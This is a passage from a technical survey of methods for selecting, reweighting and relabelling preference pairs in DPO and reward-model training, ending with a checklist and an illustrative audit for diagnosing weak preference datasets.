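| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Explicit margin, most positive | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Both margins large | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| All pairs | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

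These results contradict those of Qi and colleagues, even though both groups used UltraFeedback. One reason may be that Deng and colleagues trained their selecting model on a sample of the same dataset, so a strongly negative margin means that a pair contradicts the pattern in the other pairs, as a mislabelled pair would. They also took a more extreme slice, about 3% of UltraFeedback instead of 10%. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a result 46 points below random selection. Until somebody tests both selecting models in one experiment, it is safer to remove pairs with negative margins, or check their labels, before looking for hard pairs. Qi and colleagues' derivation assumes that the margins are not negative.

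The row in which both margins are large is Deng and colleagues' own method, BeeS. It converts each margin to a probability between 0 and 1 that the label is right, using a straight-line scale with cut-offs at both ends. It then combines the two as independent evidence:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

In BeeS, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 combine to give 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69, so one low margin is enough to push a pair down the ranking. BeeS therefore favours pairs with a large implicit margin, whereas alignment potential penalizes them. Both can work because the margins come from different models. A large margin from a small model trained on a sample of the dataset is evidence that the label is right, while a large difference in likelihood under the untrained policy is a sign that the policy already separates the responses.

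### Counting the differences that do not matter

Margin rules ignore how else two responses differ. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, divide the quality gap by the total amount of difference, so that a pair scores well when most of what separates the responses is quality. DCRM stands for distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

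Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward gap, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance (the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other), and $p_\Delta$ is the size of the reference log-ratio. Suppose one pair has a reward gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 400 and a log-ratio of 50. Its score is $0.0100/451$, or 0.000022. A second pair with a reward gap of 0.03, an edit distance of 200 and a log-ratio of 20 scores $0.0075/221$, or 0.000034, so it ranks higher despite its smaller reward gap.

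Edit distance grows with length, so ranking pairs from different prompts by DCRM would favour short responses. Huang and Goyal mostly avoid the problem by choosing among responses to the same prompt. They sample five responses per prompt, compute DCRM for every possible pair and keep the pair with the highest value.

Across a collection of trained models, the average DCRM of the training data had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. Choosing pairs by DCRM instead of by reward gap raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 22.8% to 24.8% when the model wrote its own responses, and from 19.4% to 21.7% when Mistral-7B wrote them. For Llama-2-7B, the gain was 1.9 points with Mistral's responses and almost nothing with its own, perhaps because these were already similar to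 one another.

The reward gap is still the most important term in the formula. When Huang and Goyal removed it for Llama-2-7B and chose the most similar responses, the win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%. Removing edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard result, so the evidence does not show that every term is needed.

They also checked whether models learn the irrelevant differences. GPT-4o-mini named the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs, then compared a model's answers from before and after training in the same way. The kinds of difference common in the pairs were also common between the old and new answers. In one dataset, every chosen response came from Gemma-2-9B and every rejected one from Mistral-7B, which uses fewer emojis. Training on it lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score from 14.2% to 10.3%, and the model's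 answers took on Gemma's style.

A selection rule that favours wide gaps can accidentally create the same problem, because it tends to keep pairs with one response from a strong source and one from a weak source. He and colleagues compared a balanced mixture with a dataset in which the model being trained wrote every chosen response and other models wrote every rejected one. The average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4, and to 15.9 when the roles were reversed. After applying any rule, a team should therefore count how often each source appears among the chosen and the rejected responses.

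### Why the rules keep different pairs

In UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins. Many pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative explicit ones, and vice versa. Implicit margins from 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama models agreed closely, so a small model can replace a larger one of the same family. Two reward models with similar RewardBench scores agreed less well. Among several responses, the two that one model scored furthest apart often received similar scores from the other.

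Neither margin is better in general. In the table above, explicit margins did far better on Reddit summaries, and implicit margins did better on HH-RLHF. With Llama-3-8B models, selecting by implicit margin was about three points better on UltraFeedback's original responses, while selecting by explicit margin was one to two points better on responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. BeeS beat the better of the two margins by only 0.2 to 1.3 points in these runs. Its main advantage is that a team does not have to know in advance which margin will fail.

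A pair's value also depends on the model being trained. Huang and Goyal trained two models on the same pairs of Gemma-2-9B responses, and the win rate rose by 3.3 points for Llama-2-7B and 10.4 points for Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-2-7B reached a win rate of 22.4% with pairs of its own responses and 15.9% with the Gemma pairs, while Llama-3.2-1B reached 22.8% with its own and 24.6% with Gemma's. The log-ratios partly explain this, since each model did better with the pairs that had the lower average log-ratio. The averages for Llama-2-7B were 32 for its own pairs and 92 for Gemma's, and those for Llama-3.2-1B were 120 and 85.

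Qi and colleagues used models from three families to select pairs from Skywork, and the reward models trained on these selections scored between 74.9% and 75.9% on RewardBench. They interpret their results as showing that a pair is about as difficult for one model as for another. But similar scores do not show that the three selections contained the same pairs, and all three selections were used to train the same kind of reward model.

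### Testing a rule before relying on it

Most of this evidence comes from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained on responses to UltraFeedback prompts and evaluated by GPT-4 or a related model. The gains may be smaller for larger models. Training on the tenth of UltraFeedback that Deng and colleagues kept, rather than on all of it, raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B but only 0.2 points for Qwen-2.5-14B. A rule that keeps pairs in a certain style may also score well because the judge is biased towards that style. The loss in reasoning on Skywork would not show up in a chat benchmark.

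Many of the differences are also within the range that Xie, Foster and colleagues attribute to the random seed, including the three-point difference between Xiao and colleagues' best pairing and pairing the best of five samples with the worst. The large effects are more trustworthy, such as the clear harm from very narrow gaps, from using the lowest-scoring of hundreds of samples, and from pairs with strongly negative margins.

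A team can start by removing those pairs, then compare any finer rule with a random subset of the same size, using at least two seeds and a test with checkable answers. The random subset is essential because a subset can beat the full dataset even when the rule used to choose it adds nothing. The team should also store the discarded pairs, because other losses can still use pairs whose small explicit margin makes them a poor fit for the standard DPO loss.

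## Training on pairs whose difference is small or doubtful

Discarding every close pair can remove much of a dataset. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* that the two responses' ratings differ by less than one point in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs. They sampled 5,000 pairs from each of three ranges of rating gap and used DPO to train Llama-3-8B separately on each set. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell steadily as the gap narrowed.

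Weak updates and noisy labels explain part of that decline. Close pairs can also do harm under DPO, because training on them can make the chosen response less likely.

### How a near-identical pair lowers the chosen response

In the GPT-2 Medium and Pythia runs described earlier, the chosen responses became less likely even as the gap between them and the rejected responses widened. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this "likelihood displacement". According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), Pal and colleagues had already linked it to pairs that differ by only a few edits.

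Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so to a first approximation

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx k\,(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx k\,(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2)$$

where $k$ combines the learning rate, $\beta$ and the gradient weight. The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how far lowering the rejected response also lowers the chosen one. For similar responses it is almost as large as the squared lengths. If those are 10 and 14 and the dot product is 11, the chosen response changes by $-k$ and the rejected one by $-3k$. The gap widens by $2k$ and the loss falls, but the better answer has become less likely.

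Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to name the sentiment of short messages such as "1 week to my Birthday!", using pairs of responses that differed in one word. The chosen response was "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", and the rejected one replaced "Positive" with "Negative".

1. Any words before the difference cancel out, like any shared opening.
2. At the difference, "Positive" becomes more likely and "Negative" less likely, as intended.
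3. After the difference, DPO raises "sentiment" following "Positive" and lowers it following "Negative". The size of each push is one minus the word's current probability. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. The two contexts are so alike that both pushes act on largely the same parameters, and "sentiment" becomes less likely in both.

Each additional shared word lowers the chosen response's probability further. In the experiment, that probability rose only when each response was a single word, and it fell more with a long shared ending than with a short one. The proof assumes that the model gives the shared words at least as high a probability after the right word as after the wrong one.

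Reward models do not have this problem, because only the difference between the scores they assign to the two responses matters. A policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so any probability the two responses lose goes to other responses.

### Where the lost probability goes

Training on a pair of similar responses can shift probability from the preferred response to other responses, which may be harmless paraphrases but can also mean the opposite. Razin and colleagues trained small models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

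This seems to contradict the result for single words in GPT-2 because the two analyses let different parts of the model change. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues' proof for single words lets only the last layer change, while Razin and colleagues' analysis also lets the internal representations change. When they can, training shifts the representation along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The negation that the two words share mostly cancels, and the words that align with what remains become more likely, which can include "Yes".

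In a safety training experiment, Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts and labelled refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so another model chose the better one. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the data was meant only to teach the model to refuse. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

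To find the pairs responsible, they add up the model's internal vectors over each response, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and compute

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity. If the chosen response has $H_w = (3,1)$, a rejected response at $(4,1)$ gives a score of 3, while one at $(1,3)$ gives −4. On UltraFeedback, chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores. Edit distance did not predict these losses, as Pal and colleagues had suggested it would. Shared wording matters when everything else is fixed, as in the sentiment pairs, but ordinary responses also differ in many other ways, including length.

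The score was then adjusted for length and used to filter pairs. DPO on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest adjusted scores raised the refusal rate more than DPO on all the pairs with an SFT term added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

### Sending close pairs to imitation

MixDPO, a method from Pang and colleagues, first applies DPO to pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, starting with the widest gaps. It then uses the remaining 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs for SFT on only the chosen response. This second stage does not push down a rejected response, so it cannot cause the displacement described above. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

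| Method | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw | Mistral-7B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37 | 16.77 | 5.14 |
| SelectiveDPO, which drops hard pairs | 8.85 | 30.43 | 3.91 |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs kept by CHES | 8.13 | 13.91 | – |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 | 7.67 |

These gains call for some caution. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO did worse than DPO with Llama-3-8B (16.6% against 20.4%). The DPO figures come from published models that other researchers had trained, not from runs with MixDPO's settings. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it to 1 reduced the length-controlled win rate to 6.48%, and raising it to 1.5 reduced it to 3.80%. When Pang and colleagues swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest, the win rate fell to 8.72%, below plain DPO. The closest pairs may be unusually harmful under DPO, or the result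 may be fragile.

The most direct test compared dropping the close pairs with using them for SFT, keeping the DPO stage the same. Using them for SFT clearly raised the length-controlled win rate but left the raw win rate about the same. This suggests shorter answers as much as better ones, and Pang and colleagues credit the SFT stage with reducing excess length.

### Margins that follow the strength of a preference

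Other methods keep both responses and change how hard the pair pushes. The oldest adds a target margin $m$ to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(d - m)$$

In 2023, Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 with margins of this kind, based on annotators' ratings of how much better the preferred response was. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, instead based the margins on GPT-4's sorting of pairs into four grades, from "distinctly superior" to "negligibly better/unsure". The reward model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had graded and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH-RLHF test set.

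At a gap of zero, the gradient weight is 0.5 with no margin, 0.73 with a margin of 1 and 0.95 with a margin of 3. Clear preferences, which are given larger margins, therefore have more influence on training. But a close pair with a margin of zero is still trained with the ordinary loss, which keeps widening the gap without limit.

Annotators who agree on which response is better may still disagree about how much better it is. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) instead compare two preferences at a time and record which is stronger. Their method takes the policy's current gap on the weaker pair, holds it fixed and clips it, and uses it as the margin for the stronger pair. They built the comparisons from UltraFeedback's ratings and tried two ways of sampling them. Giving every pair an equal share of the comparisons produced the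 best accuracy on held-out preferences, about eight points above the nearest baseline. Sampling at random, which included strong preferences more often, produced the best generated answers. Close pairs may therefore help in training a model to rank responses but add little when training one to write them.

A team without ratings can derive the margin from the policy, but researchers disagree about which pairs should get a larger one. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, treat a narrow gap as a sign that a pair is ambiguous and give it a smaller margin. Adding this method to SimPO raised Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 34.1% to 39.0%. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, treat a wrongly ranked pair as one the model has not learned yet and give it a larger margin, while correctly ranked pairs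 get none. They report better results than existing methods.

The two methods differ least on the pairs that look most contradictory. At a gap of −2, the gradient weight is 0.88 with no margin and 0.98 with a margin of 2, so adding the margin changes little, and removing it still leaves a wrong label with nearly full weight. At a gap of 1, adding the same margin raises the weight from 0.27 to 0.73. Which method suits a dataset depends on whether its narrow gaps come mostly from bad labels or from an untrained policy.

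### Soft labels

A team that has ratings can also turn them into soft labels. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, compute the label from the rating gap $\Delta r$, using a scale $\gamma$ that they tune on held-out pairs:

$$p = \sigma(\gamma\,\Delta r)$$

The loss has the same form as CREAM's, but uses a separate $p$ for each pair instead of the shared $C$. In Kim and colleagues' example, ratings of 10 and 1 give a label of about 0.95, and ratings of 10 and 7 give about 0.7.

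Sun, Wu and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous pair. The prompt asks how to relieve work stress, and one response recommends spending weekends hiking or cycling, while the other recommends stretching during breaks. If 60% of raters prefer hiking, a hard label records it as the winner, and a soft label records 0.6. The pair's push towards hiking is $1-\sigma(d)$ with the hard label and $0.6-\sigma(d)$ with the soft label.

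| Gap $d$ | Push with a hard label | Push with a 0.6 soft label |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.38 |

The hard label always pushes the model towards hiking, whereas the soft label does so only until the gap reaches 0.41, and it reduces the gap if other pairs push it higher.

Stopping early also limits displacement. In the numerical example above, the chosen response's log-probability fell by half a unit for every unit by which the gap in log-probabilities widened. If that ratio held and $\beta$ were 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability would fall by about 2 units at a DPO gap of 0.41 and by 10 at a gap of 2.

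Kim and colleagues found the largest gains from soft labels on noisy human data. On SHP's Reddit votes, DPO lowered Gemma-7B's MT-Bench score from 6.84 to 6.49, while soft labels raised it to 7.23. On UltraFeedback, soft labels scored only slightly higher than DPO, at 7.53 compared with 7.40.

Giving every pair the *same* soft label, or uniform smoothing, is less useful. Like CREAM, it treats clear and doubtful pairs alike. In the noise experiment described below, it did worse than plain DPO, even when the researchers set the smoothing to the true error rate.

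### Uncertainty penalties and reliability weights

Some teams have an estimate of how uncertain each response's score is, for instance from the disagreement among several reward models. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract the uncertainty $u$ from the reward before deriving DPO, which gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(d + u_w - u_l)$$

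An uncertain chosen response therefore gets a smaller update. With $u_w = 2$ and $u_l = 0$, the initial weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12. But if both scores are equally uncertain, the terms cancel and a doubtful pair keeps its full weight.

To avoid this, their preferred version multiplies each response's implicit reward by $e^{u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. But the multiplier also enlarges the gradient. If the multiplier is 1.3 for both responses, the first update is 1.3 times larger than DPO's, and it becomes smaller than DPO's only after the gap between the implicit rewards passes 1. If the policy ranks a pair against its label, the update is never smaller than DPO's. The method beat DPO in tests with GPT-2 Medium on HH-RLHF, but the formula does not reliably protect a model from wrong labels.

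Reliability weights deal with wrong labels more directly. In Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, each pair has a weight $w$, the probability that its label reports the true preference. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(w\,\sigma(d) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-d)\big)$$

A reliability weight of 1 gives DPO, a weight of ½ removes the pair's influence, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. The weight acts differently from a soft label when the gap is large in either direction. At a gap of −2, the push is 0.05 with $w = 0.6$ and 0.48 with a soft label of 0.6. At a gap of 2, the pushes are 0.04 and −0.28. Soft labels suit preferences that really are divided, and reliability weights suit pairs that have a right answer but may be mislabelled.

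The method, RW-DPO, estimates the weights during training. It starts with an ordinary DPO run, keeps a weight of 1 for every pair in which the model ranks the chosen response higher, and lowers the weights of pairs in which it ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one. Luo and colleagues tested it on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, flipping some of the labels at random. The figures are win rates against a DPO model trained on the unflipped data.

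| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Uniform label smoothing | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO, another recent method that sets its correction pair by pair, matched RW-DPO's win rates even though it corrected flipped and unflipped pairs alike. RW-DPO targeted flipped pairs more accurately, but it still caught only 30% to 31% of them and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the correct labels. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, so much of their benefit may come from restraining training in general.

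Neither method can reliably tell whether the label on a very close pair is flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that, if flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, any test for whether one label is flipped is wrong with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d^*|})$, even when the true reward gap $d^*$ is known. This minimum error rate is 2% at a gap of 4, 12% at a gap of 2 and 40% at a gap of 0.4. The experiment is easier than real data because its random flips affect clear and close pairs equally, whereas wrong labels in real data concentrate on close pairs.

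### Ties and forced choice

Pang and colleagues trained two models with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose responses had identical ratings. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7–2.9%, while Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4% to 3.3–4.2%. These changes are not much larger than the benchmark's standard error.

A team can let raters report ties and use a loss that accounts for them. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model, a response wins with probability $\sigma(d-\theta)$, where $\theta$ sets how wide a gap raters need before they choose, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\theta = 1$ and equal rewards, each response wins 27% of the time and 46% of comparisons are ties. The loss for a decided pair is then a margin loss with $m = \theta$, and the loss for a tie pulls the gap towards zero.

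But Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that raters can fail to choose for two reasons. They may be indifferent, as when asked whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. They may also be in conflict because two things they care about favour opposite choices, as when asked whether it should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers. The Bradley-Terry model represents both cases as a reward gap near zero.

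A pair can have a small reward gap because the responses are alike or because their differences cancel out, and the two cases affect training differently. If the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and warmth, an arbitrary label on two equally accurate, equally warm responses barely changes the weights, because the responses' features hardly differ. If one response instead scores three points higher on accuracy and the other three points higher on warmth, the gap is still zero when the weights are equal. But a forced choice for the more accurate response raises the weight on accuracy by 1.5 times the learning rate and lowers the weight on warmth by the same amount, and the opposite choice does the reverse. These updates are noise if raters choose at random, but if raters settle every conflict the same way, such as by always putting accuracy first, the model learns to give warmth less weight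 than they think it deserves.

Recording the conflict as a 0.5 soft label prevents the arbitrary update but doesn't show that both qualities matter. Averaging ratings has the same problem, since scores of 5 and 1 on two criteria have the same average as 3 and 3. Where criteria often conflict, a team should keep a separate label for each one and decide openly how to weigh them. Flanigan and Si found in simulations that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when the reports don't distinguish conflict from indifference. Their simulations used simple decision rules, so the size of the reduction may be different for language models.

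Some preferences also concern patterns across many decisions, so a label on a single pair cannot record them. For example, a person may object to a system that harms one group more often than others.

### Reweight, relabel or drop

Relabelling is worth doing when a better source could settle the question. The two Go programs that differed by one letter look like a tie to a weak judge, but running them shows which is right. Asking more people like the original raters is much less efficient. If 60% of them prefer one response, a majority of five votes picks it 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 picks it 85% of the time. For a question of taste, the share of votes is the answer, and a team can use it as a soft label.

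Reweighting suits a large set of moderately doubtful pairs with graded ratings or several votes each. The team should first check the soft labels against careful human judgments of a few hundred pairs. Among pairs with a soft label of 0.6, people should prefer the favoured response about 60% of the time. If they prefer it 80% of the time, $\gamma$ is too small and training will hold the model back from differences it should learn. Reliability weights work better when most labels are right and some are badly wrong, but they need a policy that has already trained on the data. In Luo and colleagues' runs, a second epoch made the flags noticeably more precise.

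Pairs with no meaningful difference, such as two refusals or two paraphrases, should be left out of DPO, though SFT can still use the chosen response if it is good. A near-identical pair whose small difference matters should stay in the dataset, but using it to train a reward model is safer than using it for DPO. If the team must use it for DPO, they should add an SFT term to the loss.

How aggressively to drop pairs depends on which other responses the policy could give. Filtering by CHES score raised refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, it lowered Llama-3-8B's chat results from 9.4% to 8.1% when it removed a tenth of the pairs and to 6.2% when it removed half. Adding an SFT term to DPO lowered them to 4.3%. An open-ended question has many good answers, so probability that leaves the chosen one often goes to another acceptable reply, and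 strong protection against displacement does more harm than good. Protection matters more for refusals of dangerous requests, because the probability they lose tends to go to answers that comply.

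## Tracing a weak dataset to its cause

A team that trains on a new preference dataset and gains almost nothing cannot tell why from the score alone. The dataset may contain pairs the model has already learned, near-duplicates, labels from a judge that favours responses based on their position, or labels that measure the wrong quality. Any of these can leave the model's performance almost unchanged. Each needs a different remedy, so the team should find the cause before choosing one.

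### Is the result really weak?

The test may be too small. By the standard formula, a test needs about 47 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer the new model 70% of the time. It needs 85 to detect a 65% preference and 194 to detect a 60% preference. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, estimates that a 60% preference needs nearer 300, and notes that the study's own human evaluations, with 24 and 16 pairs, could detect only preferences of about 85% or more.

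Test labels can also be wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) looked for labels among the 8,552 test pairs of HH-RLHF that contradict those of similar prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. Correcting them raised a DPO model's measured accuracy only from 68.5% to 69.2%. But the search covered about 5% of the pairs, and Gemini also marked the labels wrong in 18% of a random sample, so the full effect could be larger.

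### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

The first thing to check is the model's margins before training or, for a new DPO run, after a short trial run. If most margins are large and positive, the gradient has saturated.

Song and colleagues tracked groups of HH-RLHF training pairs during a new DPO run with Qwen3.5-9B. After 100 steps, the groups had nearly the same loss. By step 1,200, the margin favoured the labelled response in 71% of clean pairs, but only 41% of pairs Gemini had confirmed as contradictory. Pairs whose margins turn negative while the others grow are therefore worth relabelling. Filters that check one pair at a time before training missed over 99% of one class of these errors, because the labels looked plausible until the model had trained on similar prompts.

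Next, the team should measure how similar the two responses in each pair are, for example by word overlap or edit distance. If many pairs are near copies, the sampling method is probably the cause. Someone should read a few dozen of these pairs before deleting them, in case the small differences matter.

The third check is the swap test, which measures how often the judge's verdict changes when the order of the responses is reversed. If many verdicts flip, the team can give a few hundred of those pairs to a stronger judge. If the stronger judge's verdicts stay the same in both orders, the first judge was too weak. If they also flip, the responses may be equally good.

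A judge can be consistent and still wrong, so the fourth check compares its labels with a small human-labelled sample. The sample should contain hundreds of pairs, because agreement measured on fewer is imprecise. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a paper on a product-ranking model, reports an audit of 45 pairs in which the auditor, another language model, agreed with 43 labels. That is 96% agreement, with a 95% interval of 85% to 99%. With 200 pairs and 75% agreement, the interval is 69% to 81%.

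People are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that typical annotators, not just a few careless ones, often gave clearly different scores to similar prompts and responses. A team should show some pairs to the same person twice to measure this. If people repeat their own verdict 85% of the time and their errors are random, even a perfect judge would agree with them only 92% of the time. A judge that agrees with them 80% of the time would then be right about 86% of the time.

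The last check is a control run of SFT on the chosen responses alone. If SFT matches DPO, the rejected responses contribute nothing. If SFT helps and DPO does not, the contrast between chosen and rejected responses is teaching the model something harmful or making the chosen responses less likely. If neither helps, the chosen responses are probably no better than what the model already writes, and the contrast adds nothing useful either.

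| Symptom | Check | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss is low from the first step | Margins before training | The model already separates the responses | Harder prompts or new responses |
| Some margins turn negative while others grow | Margins after a trial run | Labels that contradict the rest of the data | Relabel those pairs with a better judge |
| Margins grow slowly, or chosen responses become less likely | Distance between responses | Near copies | More samples per prompt, or a built-in difference |
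| Margins stay small although the responses differ | Swap test | The judge follows position | Average both orders, or use a stronger judge |
| Verdicts hold in both orders, but answers do not improve | Human-labelled sample | The judge follows length, style or a blind spot | A judge without the same bias |
| SFT gains as much as DPO | SFT control | Rejected responses add nothing | A different source of rejected responses |
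| Neither SFT nor DPO helps | SFT control | Chosen responses are no better than the model's own | Better chosen responses |
| Training accuracy is very high, but answers do not improve | Classifier on surface features | Length or source style predicts the label | One source for both responses, with similar lengths |
| People like the new answers, but the target quality is unchanged | Separate ratings of that quality | The preferences concern something else | Pairs that differ in the target quality |
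| Accuracy is high on similar prompts and low on the intended ones | Accuracy by type of prompt | The pairs do not cover the comparisons that matter | New pairs from the intended prompts |

### High accuracy for the wrong reason

A dataset can produce high training accuracy and still be weak. *More is Less* found that preference pairs from mixed sources lowered the training loss without making models safer. A linear classifier could almost perfectly tell GPT-4o's chosen responses from the model's own rejected ones. Jailbreak attempts on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 56% of the time after it was trained on such pairs, compared with 16% when it had written both responses.

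Removing the obvious cues did not solve the problem. In a similar dataset that paired human-chosen responses with the model's own, matching the average lengths changed the success rate of attacks from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting artefacts gave 60%, and matching the responses' relevance to the prompt gave 53%. With only 100 test prompts, none of these changes is distinguishable from noise. Taking both responses from one source is therefore safer than removing a source's style one cue at a time. The safest models came from data that the classifier could separate moderately well. If it cannot separate the responses at all, the labels may be close to random.

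Several weak cues can combine into a strong one. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and measured how well their scores separated chosen from rejected responses, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All ten models were below 0.74 when given only the text. Adding length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt raised the best result to 0.84, although each feature had little effect alone. A surface-feature classifier should therefore use all its features together. *DynaCF* (2026) adds confident wording and template phrases to the usual features.

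The team can test for length bias more simply by splitting the held-out pairs according to whether the longer or the shorter response won. If a reward model is right on 90% of the pairs where the longer response won but only 40% of the rest, it has mostly learned to prefer longer responses.

### A clear preference about something else

A label can be reliable and still carry no information about the quality a team wants to improve. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected clinicians' votes between pairs of answers to medical questions. The clinicians, who did not know which models had written the answers, also rated each answer from −2 to +2 on several qualities. The table shows how the preferred answer's rating compared with the other's in the 5,168 comparisons with complete data.

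| Quality | Preferred answer rated higher | Rated the same | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Between 39% and 46% of votes thus carried no positive signal on a given quality, and 19.8% carried none on any quality. Clinicians seldom chose the more harmful answer; far more often, they saw no difference in harm and chose for another reason. Such a vote can pass the swap test and match other experts' votes, but a model trained on it to be safer learns about something other than harm.

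Elhassan and colleagues also measured what predicted the votes. Length, clarity and completeness explained the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure where 1 is a perfect fit). The two groups of features overlap heavily, since all the features together reached only 0.731. Clarity and completeness also matter in a medical answer, so the result does not show that the clinicians mistook polish for quality. The five-point scale may also be too coarse to show small differences in safety.

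The remedy is to rate both responses in each pair on the target quality and train only on the pairs whose ratings differ. For harmlessness, that would leave 58% of these comparisons, including the 4% whose labels the team should reverse.

### An audit of 10,000 pairs

The numbers in this example are invented. A team takes a policy already trained with DPO and trains it further on 10,000 new pairs, which a judge labelled once each. The team wants more accurate answers, but accuracy barely changes.

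| Finding | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's margin is already above 4 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| The responses are near copies with no meaningful difference | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| The verdict changes when the order is reversed | 2,200 | 3,300 |
| The chosen response is more than twice as long, and people agree with the judge only half the time | 900 | 2,400 |
| The chosen response is no more accurate | 1,080 | 1,320 |

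The last two rows are estimates from a sample. People labelled 300 of the 3,300 pairs that passed the swap test and agreed with the judge on 241, or 80%. They agreed on 41 of the 82 pairs with a much longer chosen response (50%) and on 200 of the other 218 (92%). They also rated the responses for accuracy, and the chosen response was more accurate in 120 of those 218 pairs. The team therefore expects about 1,320 of the remaining 2,400 pairs to teach accuracy, but it needs accuracy ratings for all 2,400 to identify them.

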